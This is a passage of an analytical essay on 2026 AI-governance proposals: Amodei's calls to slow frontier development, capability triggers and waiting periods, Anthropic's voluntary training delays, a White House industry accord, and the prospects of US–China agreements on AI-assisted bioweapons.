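I find that judgement mostly convincing about honesty, but less so about what companies can do. Within eight months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had paused important training twice without waiting for its competitors. Those pauses lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI had fixed its security, so they don't show that a company could sustain a long halt over ambiguous biological evidence. They do suggest that short halts with clear conditions for resuming are more realistic than Anthropic's reasoning implied. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* sensibly cautions that nobody outside the company was there to enforce its decision.

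### What the autumn 2026 proposals would trigger

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which he distinguished from halting training. The Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building better AI had persuaded him. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. None of these steps, as he lists them, includes a capability level at which a training run must stop.

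In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also outlines possible legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model. The government could block both releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes and discusses these proposals.

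According to Lifland, Amodei also sees promise in blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This capability trigger is the closest thing to a halt rule in the autumn proposals. It would work much like Anthropic's 2023 rule, but the government could enforce it. This description does not specify which test would show that a model had reached a threshold, or what would happen while the answer was uncertain. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputed judgement calls, given the state of the science.

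Amodei also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He designed the wait for a different purpose, but it could give uplift trials time to run. A well-prepared laboratory trial might take 70 to 84 days, so it could finish within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The company could still train its next model by other means during the wait, but slower progress would use up less of the safety margin while the trial ran.

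Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which is long enough only for a short planning trial. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei says the company is taking such steps to show that it believes in his principles, not in response to a test. Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

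Anthropic had earlier drafted a proposal for Congress with a different trigger. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft, which Politico obtained in October, would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An uplift trial doesn't measure either, so someone would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how many would succeed with the model's help and how much harm they would do.

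The effect of such a law would also depend on how it treated small chances of enormous harm. In the 2025 survey, the median expert expected the yearly risk of an epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, which amounts to at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, far above 50. But no such epidemic would occur in 98 or 99 years out of 100, and a company could argue that its model did not threaten to cause one.

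The US government has preferred to leave such decisions to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. This voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but none of these measures sets a level of danger at which training must stop. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

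The accord could still help enforce a future halt rule. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could check whether a trial had tested the right model and whether staff had acted on the result, but they would need a rule to enforce.

Lifland and Westover would rather not make a slowdown depend on tests finding danger. Westover compares that approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Lifland favours limits on the computation that companies use for AI research, and would pause that research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. This avoids the problem of slow trials, but it would impose a halt before anyone had shown which models were dangerous, and many governments would find that hard to defend.

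### Agreements with China and their sceptics

Contacts between the United States and China have fallen short of all these proposals. Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could spread a warning quickly after an accident or an attack, but it does not require either country to stop training.

Sceptics of an agreement on AI and biological weapons can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans the weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Verifying limits on AI could be even harder, because a developer can copy a model in minutes. Countries would also hesitate to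 share detailed trial results, which might show others where a model is most useful to an attacker.

The precedent is weaker evidence against a narrow agreement about novices. The Soviet Union cheated because it wanted the weapons for itself, but neither the United States nor China gains anything when an untrained person can make one. Both could agree to keep AI help with making these weapons away from the public and still distrust each other's military research. An agreement to halt training would require much more, since each government would have to give up models it wants for many other purposes.
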